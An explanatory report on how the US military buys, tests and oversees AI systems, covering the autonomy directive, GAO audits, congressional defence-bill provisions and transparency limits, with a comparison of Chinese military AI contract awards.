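The official who authorises the system's security relies on network tests and a list of components, and may have to take a supplier's word for what a closed component contains. Lawyers then decide whether the weapon is lawful. They ask, for example, whether troops can direct it at a military target or whether it would strike soldiers and civilians alike. For an AI weapon, the answer depends partly on its error rates, so the lawyers need reliable test results.

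What a supplier may withhold depends on its contract, but the usual gaps differ from step to step.

| Step | Who signs | What a supplier may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor tests | The company, then the programme office on acceptance | Source code, training data and results of discarded versions |
| Developmental tests | The programme manager | Training data and the model's inner workings |
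| Operational tests | The armed service's test agency; for major programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also approves the plan | Logs that show which part failed |
| Security authorisation | An authorising official | Source code of closed components |
| Legal review | Military or Pentagon lawyers | Results from conditions the contract did not cover |
| Review of an autonomous weapon | Three senior officials, twice | Anything the earlier testers did not obtain |

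### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires both kinds to be tested realistically and designed so that people can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz, who presented the 2023 revision to reporters as a Pentagon official, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although officials often cite such a rule.

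Before full development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group gathers the information for these officials, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Most semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive weapons, such as operator-supervised guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, don't need this review.

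Much therefore depends on whether a weapon is labelled autonomous or semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can act autonomously. Where the difference is a software setting, an update could change it without any change to the hardware. The Department of Defense directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Maven Smart System does not fire weapons, so it is probably excluded too.

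President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave Hegseth until 3 September and requires a new review every year. The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, though Hegseth could have issued another without publishing it. Senator Gallego's office had asked Hegseth to explain by 26 June how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American troops by mistake.

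The Pentagon has changed its doctrine for choosing targets, and the April 2026 version envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, but under the 2023 directive the three reviewers could approve a weapon that works differently.

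A Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Hegseth could then no longer drop those rules by himself. If the rules do become law, it will most likely be as part of the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of that bill in July, but the Senate had not taken up its own by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both versions expire if Congress does not agree on a final text by 3 January 2027.

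### Why tested parts do not make a tested system

Suppose the drone must detect a vehicle, then identify it, then track it, and each function succeeds 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three succeed 0.95³, or 85.7%, of the time. The system therefore fails on more than 14% of attempts, even though each company can truthfully report a failure rate of 5%.

Even 85.7% may be too high, because each function may work less well in the chain than it did alone. The second company may have tested its software on sharp, centred pictures of vehicles, while the first company's detector sends it blurred pictures of half-hidden vehicles. Interface standards can ensure that the pictures arrive in the right format, but not that they are good enough to use.

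The other assumption, that the errors are independent, is less likely to hold when the companies share training data. Suppose all three companies trained their models on the same images, nearly all taken in clear weather. The drone flies 90% of its missions in clear weather, where each function succeeds 99% of the time, and 10% in fog, where each succeeds only 59% of the time. Each function still succeeds 95% of the time on average. The table shows the results if errors are independent within each kind of weather, and includes the case of a second detector installed as a backup.

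| Outcome | If all errors were independent | With shared data, all missions | With shared data, in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three functions succeed | 85.7% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| At least one of two detectors finds the vehicle | 99.75% | 98.3% | 83.2% |

The shared weakness makes the chain of three more reliable on average, because the failures tend to happen on the same missions. But the drone works only about one time in five in fog, which a programme manager who looked only at the average would miss. The backup detector also gives much less protection than it seems to, since the two detectors both miss the vehicle nearly seven times as often as independent ones would.

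None of the three companies can discover this from its own tests, and each may regard its dataset as a trade secret, so the integrator or the programme office has to ask all of them where their data came from. If they refuse, testers can look for shared weaknesses by trying the complete system in fog, snow and dust and reporting the results for each condition separately.

### When a supplier changes its model

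A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary software can often work out which functions the change affects. But retraining can change every weight in a model, so improving it at one task may make it worse at another. The drone's detector could improve from 99% to 99.8% in clear weather, fall from 59% to 52% in fog and still average 95%. A change in one company's model can also make another company's work less well, for example if the tracking software was adjusted to suit the old detector's output.

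Repeating every test for each new version would be slow. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 95% of the time, testers need 59 successes in a row, or 236 in total for the same confidence in each of four kinds of weather. If the system fails once, they need more trials. If the supplier releases a version every month, testers will not fly 236 missions for each one. They can instead rerun thousands of stored cases in simulation and keep live flights for the functions that the update is most likely to affect. This works only if the simulation reproduces the conditions that cause failures.

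The June memorandum requires government approval for material changes to a system, so an official has to decide which updates are material. That is hard to judge from a supplier's description, because the supplier may not know everything its retraining has changed.

### A study of the software acquisition pathway

The Pentagon's software acquisition pathway is a set of rules for buying software in short cycles of building, testing and release. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether a programme office could buy AI by following these rules. They invented two programmes. The first was for a targeting aid that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a person. It would run on computers near the front with unreliable connections. The second was for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient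 flights, and it served as a control because a gap that affected both programmes would be a weakness in the rules for all software.

They took each programme through five "episodes" of planning and asked whether officials could tell what to do from the rules and the Pentagon's separate guidance on AI. They rated the guidance explicit if it gave a direct instruction, partial if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and absent if there was none.

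| Episode | Rating for the targeting aid | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where data came from, how good the labels are or which version was used |
| Testing | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in separate documents that an office may overlook |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
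| Updates and monitoring | Partial | No set trigger for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No fixed point at which officials check that a person can override the system |

The rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner. Lugo and Davis conclude that the Pentagon has AI policies but has not turned them into documents and decisions required of every programme. They propose an AI branch of the pathway, with an annex on training data and written triggers for monitoring, retraining and returning to an earlier version.

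A study of two invented programmes cannot show how often real offices encounter these gaps. It covers planning only, and one of its two authors assigned all the ratings, so another reader of the rules might have rated them differently. The rating for updates may be generous because it relies heavily on a White House budget office memo about buying AI, which was written mainly for civilian agencies and probably doesn't bind a targeting-system programme.

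The Pentagon has since addressed part of the problem with records. An instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This clearly covers an AI assistant that writes code for the drone, but it is less clear whether it covers the data used to build the model that picks out the drone's targets.

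### The people who test and monitor

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to the secretary and to Congress, not to the officials who run the programmes. In 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the director's staff. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, and a smaller staff must either examine fewer programmes or examine each less closely. The effect of the cuts does not appear to have been measured publicly. Measuring it would be difficult, because a fault that a cancelled test would have caught may only appear years later, in a classified report.

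Staffing figures exist only for a different office, the Responsible AI Division, which helps programmes apply the Pentagon's principles for AI. GAO found that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

GAO also questioned one official from each of ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after troops received it, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage, so officials may not have planned the monitoring yet. Still, the answers are consistent with the gap that Lugo and Davis found in the rules on updates.

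Hegseth has also changed who tests unmanned systems. Under Project Agincourt, his plan of 30 September 2026 for the new Autonomous Warfare Command, the office that manages unmanned systems is responsible for developmental testing. Task Force Autonomous Warfare is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers who work alongside troops will quickly learn what they need. But the testers' superiors will also be responsible for deploying the weapons, which makes it harder for testers to report that a weapon isn't ready.

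### Responsibility after a failure

Suppose the drone's targeting aid mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher, and an officer approves a strike that kills people. The model's developer had few pictures of lorries in snow. The integrator had set the software to report doubtful matches, and the programme office had accepted the system without a winter test.

The commander answers for the decision to attack. According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the directive requires those who authorise or operate such weapons to act "with appropriate care" and under the law of war. However, an officer who reasonably trusted an approved system is unlikely to be punished. Whether that trust is reasonable depends partly on the time available. Steckler cites an official's claim that, with Claude integrated into Maven, the military could process 5,000 targets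 a day. If 20 officers split those targets and each worked a 12-hour shift, they would each have less than three minutes per target.

The programme office answers to its superiors and to Congress for the requirements it set and the tests it accepted. Its officials may lose their posts, but victims can rarely sue the government, because US law largely protects it from claims arising from combat or from injuries to its own troops in service.

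The integrator must repair a system that does not meet the contract, but a system that fails in snow may still meet a contract that never mentioned snow. A company sued over a faulty design may also have a defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected contractors that follow reasonably precise specifications approved by the government, provided they warn officials of dangers that they know about and the officials don't. This rule is hard to apply to a trained model, because officials may approve a required success rate but nobody specifies the weights. It also gives a company a reason to disclose the faults it knows about, but little reason to look for others.

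A model supplier that is a subcontractor answers to the integrator, under a licence that may limit its liability. Trump's memorandum gives agencies a stronger sanction. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies, and this applies to subcontractors too. Those policies include reliability, but one unreliable model would hardly amount to a pattern of conduct.

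Investigators have to establish what went wrong before officials can assign responsibility. Without a record linking the drone's software to its training data, they may be unable to tell a coding error from poisoned data or a tampered model, and each company can then plausibly blame another. The programme office can prevent much of this confusion by requiring common logs and a named version of every part before the first flight, while the suppliers still want the contract.

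### Faster tests

Supporters of faster approval argue that people also die while a system awaits approval. Suppose a base that faces ten drone attacks a month can either install a defence now that stops 60% of them or wait six months for one that stops 80%. If it waits, it faces 60 attacks unprotected, 36 of which the weaker system would have stopped. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay in this way when they approve counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he also ordered officials to reuse one another's test results, to give interim approval where tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and to finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new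 risk.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, agrees that the military is too slow and should accept more operational risk, but he argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing rather than eliminate it. Eliminating tests could endanger soldiers and slow the spread of AI, because troops will not rely on systems they distrust. He wants clear minimum requirements and more investment in test sites and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

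Much of Hegseth's memo is compatible with this. Two services gain nothing by running the same test twice, and interim approval makes sense for a jammer that can do little harm if it fails. The disagreement is over what counts as the same system and the same use. A radar that passed its tests in Arizona will probably work in Poland, but an AI detector trained on desert images may not, even if its software is identical. Officials who reused the detector's result would be relying on a test done under different conditions. Time limits are also safer for a defence against unmanned drones than for a weapon that might hit a crewed aircraft or a civilian.

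The leaders of Project Agincourt want to rely more on results from the field. They wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat exposes systems to conditions that no test range can reproduce, but it is a poor way to measure error rates. Although troops usually learn what a system attacked, they often never find out which targets it missed. To use combat as a test, the Pentagon would need to keep the sensor recordings from each mission and pay people to search them for those targets.

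## What Congress, auditors and the public can find out

Officials and contractors know the most about a military AI project, and everyone else depends on what they disclose. Congressional committees can demand reports and withhold funding. Auditors can read contracts and interview the officials who manage them. Journalists and citizens rely on public spending records, information requests and leaks. All of them learn more about prime contractors than about subcontractors.

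### What the committees see

The armed services committees of the House and Senate write the annual defence policy bill, and an appropriations subcommittee in each chamber provides the money. The intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, so they gained a clearer view of Project Maven when part of it moved to one of those agencies, NGA, in 2023.

A new project often first reaches these committees as part of a large budget request. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the Trump administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production in fiscal 2027. It wanted both sums through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority, outside the annual defence budget. The Pentagon argued that reconciliation suited large one-time investments.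 House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated" and wanted recurring purchases in the annual bill. They were defending their own influence, but annual funding does help oversight, because officials who need new money every year have to explain how they spent the last sum.

Officials must also give the defence committees advance notice of some agreements, but the thresholds are high. For a prototype agreement, the threshold is $500 million. The four AI laboratories' agreements of 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, but each was separate and none reached the threshold.

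If the Pentagon does not answer a congressional committee's question, the committee can ask the contractor. President Trump made this harder with an executive order on 20 November 2026. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) reports that contractors and subcontractors must now tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider protected by **executive privilege**, the doctrine that lets a president keep certain internal communications confidential. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones, though agencies must consider what penalty is appropriate.

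The White House says that some congressional leaders have harassed private companies to intrude on the president's privileges. Presidents of both parties have resisted inquiries by claiming such privileges, but the protection is far from absolute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). A drone's test results, for example, have little to do with confidential advice to a president. Still, a supplier that depends on Pentagon contracts has a strong reason to follow the White House's instructions rather than dispute them in court.

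The order came less than three weeks after Democrats, who have made government contracts one of their main targets for investigation, won both chambers in the midterm elections. White House Counsel Will Scharf told the Democrats in a letter that they could not compel compliance because they were not yet in the majority. They will take control of the committees on 3 January 2027. Scharf has also told agencies to get White House approval before agreeing to appear before Congress.

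### What the auditors found

Unlike the Pentagon's inspector general, GAO, Congress's auditor, works outside the department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that many parts of the department were already buying, developing or using AI, but that neither the department as a whole nor the Army, Navy or Air Force had guidance on how to buy it. GAO asked 13 private companies how they bought AI, and some stressed the need to consider intellectual property and data rights when negotiating a contract. GAO recommended that the Pentagon write department-wide guidance and that the three military departments then write their own, and the Pentagon agreed.

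GAO's published record lists its main recommendation to the Pentagon as partly addressed and the other three as open. By May 2025 the CDAO had drafted a decision aid for buyers, but it was still under internal review. The Army, Navy and Air Force were waiting for the CDAO to finish before writing or updating their own guidance. These entries predate Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which gave some instructions on contracts but, in Courtney's judgement, left practical gaps in how the services buy AI.

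In April 2026 GAO published a wider review, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*. The auditors examined 13 AI purchases: four at the Pentagon, four at the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs and two at the GSA. They analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. The Pentagon's four were NGA's part of Maven, an Air Force chatbot, Project Linchpin and a targeting aid for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle.

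Some of the agencies defined a need and looked for a supplier, while others accepted what a supplier offered. The GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that the agency had not asked for. Accepting what a vendor offers is a quick way to get new technology, but if the contract has no terms for AI, the agency may have little protection when costs rise or the model becomes less reliable. Most of the contracts and agreements were for services rather than products, since a model needs checking for as long as people use it. GAO thought it was too soon to say which approaches worked best.

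Officials at every agency GAO consulted described the same six problems:

- too few technical experts
- uncertainty over rights to data and intellectual property
- contracting that was too slow for AI
- poorly defined requirements
- difficulty in testing models before and after purchase
- unpredictable costs

The Army ran into the last problem with the XM-30. Proposals for its AI included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet, which implies roughly 1,700 vehicles. The Army rejected the price and is looking for a cheaper form of licence.

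Maven's managers told GAO that the Pentagon first funded the project without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. The managers could not hold suppliers accountable for weekly deliveries that the contracts did not clearly describe. They have since added performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. The lack of clear requirements makes the inspector general's favourable finding on Maven's monitoring less reassuring, because a contract with few requirements is easy to monitor correctly.

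GAO's main criticism was that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for detecting signs of suicide risk because it was not enough of an improvement to justify its cost. Officials did not write down the lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. Disaster officials found that a model for assessing storm damage confused different types of dwelling, and they did not document this either. Officials at all four agencies said that no policy required them to keep such records. GAO recommended that each agency adopt such a policy and send the lessons to a shared federal repository, and all four agreed.

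The same gap matters more at the Pentagon, where staff on one programme may be unable to see another's work. If Maven's managers had learned in 2018 which contract terms they needed, a shared record could have helped later programmes avoid the same mistake. But a repository open to the whole government can include only the information from classified programmes that officials are willing to release.

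GAO can see more than the public can. Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their uses of AI, but the Pentagon is exempt. For its review, GAO chose four cases, with officials' help, from a classified list of over 200 AI activities, and it warns that they do not represent AI purchases in general. The review took 18 months, and GAO gave less attention to the agreements that the Pentagon signed with the AI laboratories in 2025, while the review was under way.

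### Following a dollar

Congress usually approves money for a programme or a type of work, so a budget does not show which companies will receive it. Maven's early contract shows how much outsiders could learn about each later payment. Under that contract, CrowdFlower was a **second-tier subcontractor**, a company that works for another subcontractor.

| Step | Recipient | How outsiders learned of it |
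|---|---|---|
| Pentagon to prime contractor | ECS Federal | Company emails; for later awards, contract records and the inspector general |
| Prime contractor to subcontractor | Google | Press reports, then leaked emails |
| Subcontractor to second tier | CrowdFlower | A press investigation in 2019 |
| Second tier to individuals | Online labellers | The investigation described the workforce but could not trace Maven's images to particular workers |

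According to the leaked emails, Google's share was 50 to 60 cents of each dollar, and the rest was for ECS and any other suppliers. No publicly available figure shows how much of Google's share went to CrowdFlower, or how much of that reached the people who drew the boxes. The public could therefore trace the money only as far as Google, and learned of CrowdFlower's involvement only through leaks and reporting.

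Today the public record of who receives the money can end even earlier, at a consortium manager or a platform owner such as Palantir. Anyone adding up the public awards would then credit the money to an intermediary.

Pentagon officials may not know much more themselves. Other transaction agreements do not automatically include the clauses that let the government examine a contractor's costs, so officials must decide which protections to negotiate. GAO warns that these agreements risk being less accountable and transparent than ordinary contracts. Congressional committees can demand the Pentagon's records and citizens can request them, but the records will not show payments that the prime contractor never had to report.

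### Information requests, leaks and employees

Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept sued under the act for records of the agreements with the four AI laboratories, with legal help from a non-government group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, more than a year after the companies had signed.

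The government removed the descriptions of products added later, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. OpenAI says its signed agreement forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. Readers cannot tell whether the blacked-out section covers how officials enforce those limits.

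It is easy to justify keeping a description of a targeting tool secret, but harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing which official supervises a system, although the hidden section may also describe technical monitoring. The documents about Google and xAI contain no such section. This does not mean that those companies accepted less oversight, because OpenAI's section appears in the amendment on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for Google's and xAI's agreements on such networks.

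Released documents can also mislead, as shown by the dispute over whether OpenAI's "minimal refusal rates" clause was only a draft. A committee or auditor with access to the full file could settle this quickly, but a journalist has to rely on the officials who released the pages.

Employees can reveal information that no public record contains, as when Google emails leaked in 2018. They can also pressure their employer, as Google's staff did over Maven. In April 2026, Google employees wrote a letter again objecting to military work, but in May the Pentagon announced an agreement to use Google's models on its classified networks.

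The staff had a weaker position the second time. According to The Intercept, in 2025 Google dropped its ban on using AI for surveillance or for technology meant mainly to injure people, so employees could no longer accuse it of breaking that rule. The Pentagon also had more suppliers to choose from than in 2018, so a refusal by Google would do less damage to the military and be more likely to benefit a competitor.

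Employees of a model developer may also know the terms of a contract without knowing what the military does with the product. Dario Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had been used in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. OpenAI's engineers inside military commands may see much more, but they are not allowed to pass classified information to uncleared colleagues or reporters.

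### Suppliers' influence on the rules

The Brennan Center argues that companies selling AI to the Pentagon also help shape the rules for buying and testing it. The released agreements support part of this argument, since they require the laboratories to advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google was to lead seminars for the military on "responsible AI" as well. A company that advises the Pentagon can recommend tests that its own model passes, or describe a risk so that its own product looks like the solution.

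GAO's findings support the usual reply that officials need the companies' expertise. Officials at all five agencies it consulted said they had too little access to data scientists and software engineers. Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to decide how to compare bids. Government scientists told GAO that no universal tests for AI exist yet, so anyone writing such tests will want to talk to the people who build the models. GAO itself consulted private companies for its 2023 report.

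Officials can take this advice without letting a supplier decide how its own product is judged. The White House budget office's guidance on buying AI says independent evaluations should use data the vendor cannot access. This guidance probably does not bind a targeting programme, but the Pentagon could adopt the same rule. It would also need enough of its own experts to notice when a supplier's advice is self-serving, and it finds such experts the hardest to recruit.

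Companies also lobby Congress. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, backed by the White House, to remove from the defence bill a measure that would have given American companies first claim on its chips, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Senator Jim Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The measure concerned exports, so the campaign is only indirect evidence about rules for military AI. Nvidia's influence also has limits, since congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach three other restrictions on chip technology to the new defence bill.

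### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of this bill contains the most detailed AI oversight rules now before Congress. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of them to a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The committee kept the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specified what a system must provide:

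- supervision by a human operator, with a way to intervene or stop the system
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough data for the operator to monitor the system
- records of the data and logic used to select targets

The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository and the targeting records would help overseers most, because inspectors could request specific documents after an accident. Without the targeting records, they might have to reconstruct a system's decision from whatever logs each supplier had chosen to keep.

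The bill would ban using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not its use in nuclear targeting. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang considers the bill's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

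Proposed new duties would require the director of operational testing to ensure that AI systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. But the Pentagon has requested a two-thirds cut to the director's budget. If Congress approved both, the office would have to evaluate more systems with far fewer people.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting, tracking and correcting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If the House kept the programme in the version it passed, incident reporting has a better chance of becoming law than the rules found only in the Senate's text.

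Outsiders could see little of how the Senate committee wrote its version of the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records that six of the committee's seven subcommittees worked on their parts in closed session. The full committee also met in private, then approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 to begin debating the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

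House and Senate leaders have since negotiated a joint version. In early December Eastland reported that they might release it within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so some version will probably become law. The public cannot know whether the joint version includes the Senate's AI rules until the leaders publish the text.

If they are not, their sponsors may soon be able to try again. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig, while Coons may leave the defence subcommittee to lead the Foreign Relations Committee. As chairman, Reed could call officials to testify and put the same rules in the committee's next bill. But if he asks a company for its own records, Trump's November order will require the company to consult the White House before answering.

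## How China, Ukraine, Israel and Britain organise the same work

China, Ukraine, Israel and Britain also divide military AI work among officials, armed forces and companies, but each does so differently. This section compares them by who directs the work, who builds the systems, who can see the whole project, and who can refuse to take part.

| | Who directs | Who builds | Who can see the whole | Who can refuse |
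|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Communist Party and military leaders | State arms firms, private firms and universities | The same leaders, in principle | Firms can avoid bidding, but open refusal is riskier |
| Ukraine | The defence ministry | Many small firms, using shared data | The ministry, partly through American software | The American software supplier |
| Israel | The armed forces | Military units, using foreign cloud services | The units themselves | Cloud companies, as far as their contracts allow |
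| Britain | The defence ministry | Arms makers, small AI firms and American software companies | The ministry, in principle | Suppliers, and the US government through export rules |

The evidence on these four countries is uneven. It is strongest on who builds China's military AI, because researchers have counted thousands of published contract awards. Most of what outsiders know about Ukraine and Britain comes from governments describing their own programmes. The evidence on Israel comes largely from journalists' investigations, one of which Microsoft partly confirmed.

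### Military-civil fusion in China

**Military-civil fusion** is the Chinese Communist Party's strategy for joining the civilian and defence economies so that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can use commercial technology and talent. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007. President Xi Jinping has put more emphasis on bringing civilian firms into defence work, although his government now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public.

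On paper, China directs this work more centrally than the United States does. A party commission makes the main decisions about military-civil fusion and coordinates the work, according to *Central Integrated Military and Civilian Development Commission*, an encyclopaedia entry. In 2016 the government listed the sectors in which it wanted private firms to contribute, including drone swarms, but it has not published most details of the plan, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US*. Janes reports in *China launches deregulation trial for private sector defence contractors* that the military's procurement agency has also tried simpler registration for private contractors.

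Local governments carry out much of the strategy through industrial parks and investment funds, and their policies differ. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), published by CNAS, a Washington research institute, counted more than 35 such funds since 2015, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion. Some did not spend what they raised, and some may have claimed more than they had. CNAS concluded that fusion was an attempt to correct a weakness, since large state firms dominated defence work and few private companies took part. In its view, American politicians who said that nearly every Chinese company already served the army were mistaking the strategy's goal for what it had achieved.

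That judgement is five years old, but the party was still trying to reform the defence industry in July 2024. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes a party resolution that sought to advance fusion but gave no details or timetable. The resolution also called for more investigations into collusion between public and private organisations, which gives managers at state arms firms a reason to hesitate before hiring promising start-ups.

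### Chinese contract awards, 2023 and 2024

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used purchase records to test whether China's military AI development is a single state project. They collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related work that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The notices listed 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked up who owned the 338 organisations that won two or more, and classed each organisation as a state-owned firm, a research institution or a "nontraditional vendor", meaning a company that does not report state ownership.

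| Repeat winners | Number | Contracts | Stated value | Share of stated value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the total value, the average contract value and the 21% of state firms' awards that had no stated value. On that estimate, state firms won about a quarter of the repeat winners' contracts but nearly two-thirds of the money. Their share of the money falls to about 45% if the total includes organisations that won only once, whose owners the researchers did not classify. Some of those were probably state firms, so 45% is a minimum for the published awards with a stated value.

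State firms are still the largest suppliers. The largest of them, the electronics group CETC, won 90 contracts, and 11 of the 15 organisations with the most awards were state firms or research institutions tied to the defence sector. But hundreds of smaller companies also sell to the PLA, and two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010. About 89% of all winners had only one or two contracts, close to the 87% that Denford and colleagues found among American federal AI contractors. The two studies cover different periods and define AI differently, but both describe a market with a few large suppliers and many small ones.

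The line between state and private companies is less clear than it appears in the table, because the researchers relied on what companies say about themselves. iFlytek Digital, the most successful nontraditional vendor with 20 contracts, belonged until 2021 to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with links to the state, and its new owners were iFlytek executives. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA's missile force a combat drone, is one of the first known non-state suppliers of a complete weapon. Its founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in it. Such firms can bring new ideas, but calling them independent of the state would be misleading.

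Universities make it even harder to separate civilian from military suppliers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts, and seven universities with close military ties won 114 between them. Civilian universities also won contracts, including one awarded to Tsinghua University for software that generates virtual targets for drones. McFaul and colleagues stress that these contracts were for work with clear military uses.

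McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, almost the same rate as state firms (63%). They take this as a sign of real competition, but the evidence is weak because they calculated the rates only for organisations that had won at least twice. More than 2,200 bidders never won anything, and excluding them raises the success rate of whichever group they belong to. The notices also name at most three bidders per contract.

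The number of notices grew from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, although McFaul and colleagues report 16%. Some of these purchases may involve little AI, since the researchers counted data collection, virtual reality and any hardware that might run AI. They sorted the notices with keywords and a language model, and checked by hand the ones where the two methods disagreed.

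### What secret awards would hide

The sample leaves out every classified award. The contracts with a stated value totalled $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces, so the public notices are very unlikely to cover all of the work. They are also not a random sample of it, because a company that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid for work that the PLA never advertises, and major weapons contracts have traditionally gone straight to state firms.

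The omission of secret awards probably makes state firms look less dominant than they are. If secret awards were worth ten times as much as the repeat winners' public contracts, and state firms won 90% of that secret spending, their overall share would be about 88% instead of 63%. Nobody outside China knows the real figures, and some secret work must go to private companies too. The notices show that many civilian organisations supply the PLA, but not what share of its military AI they build.

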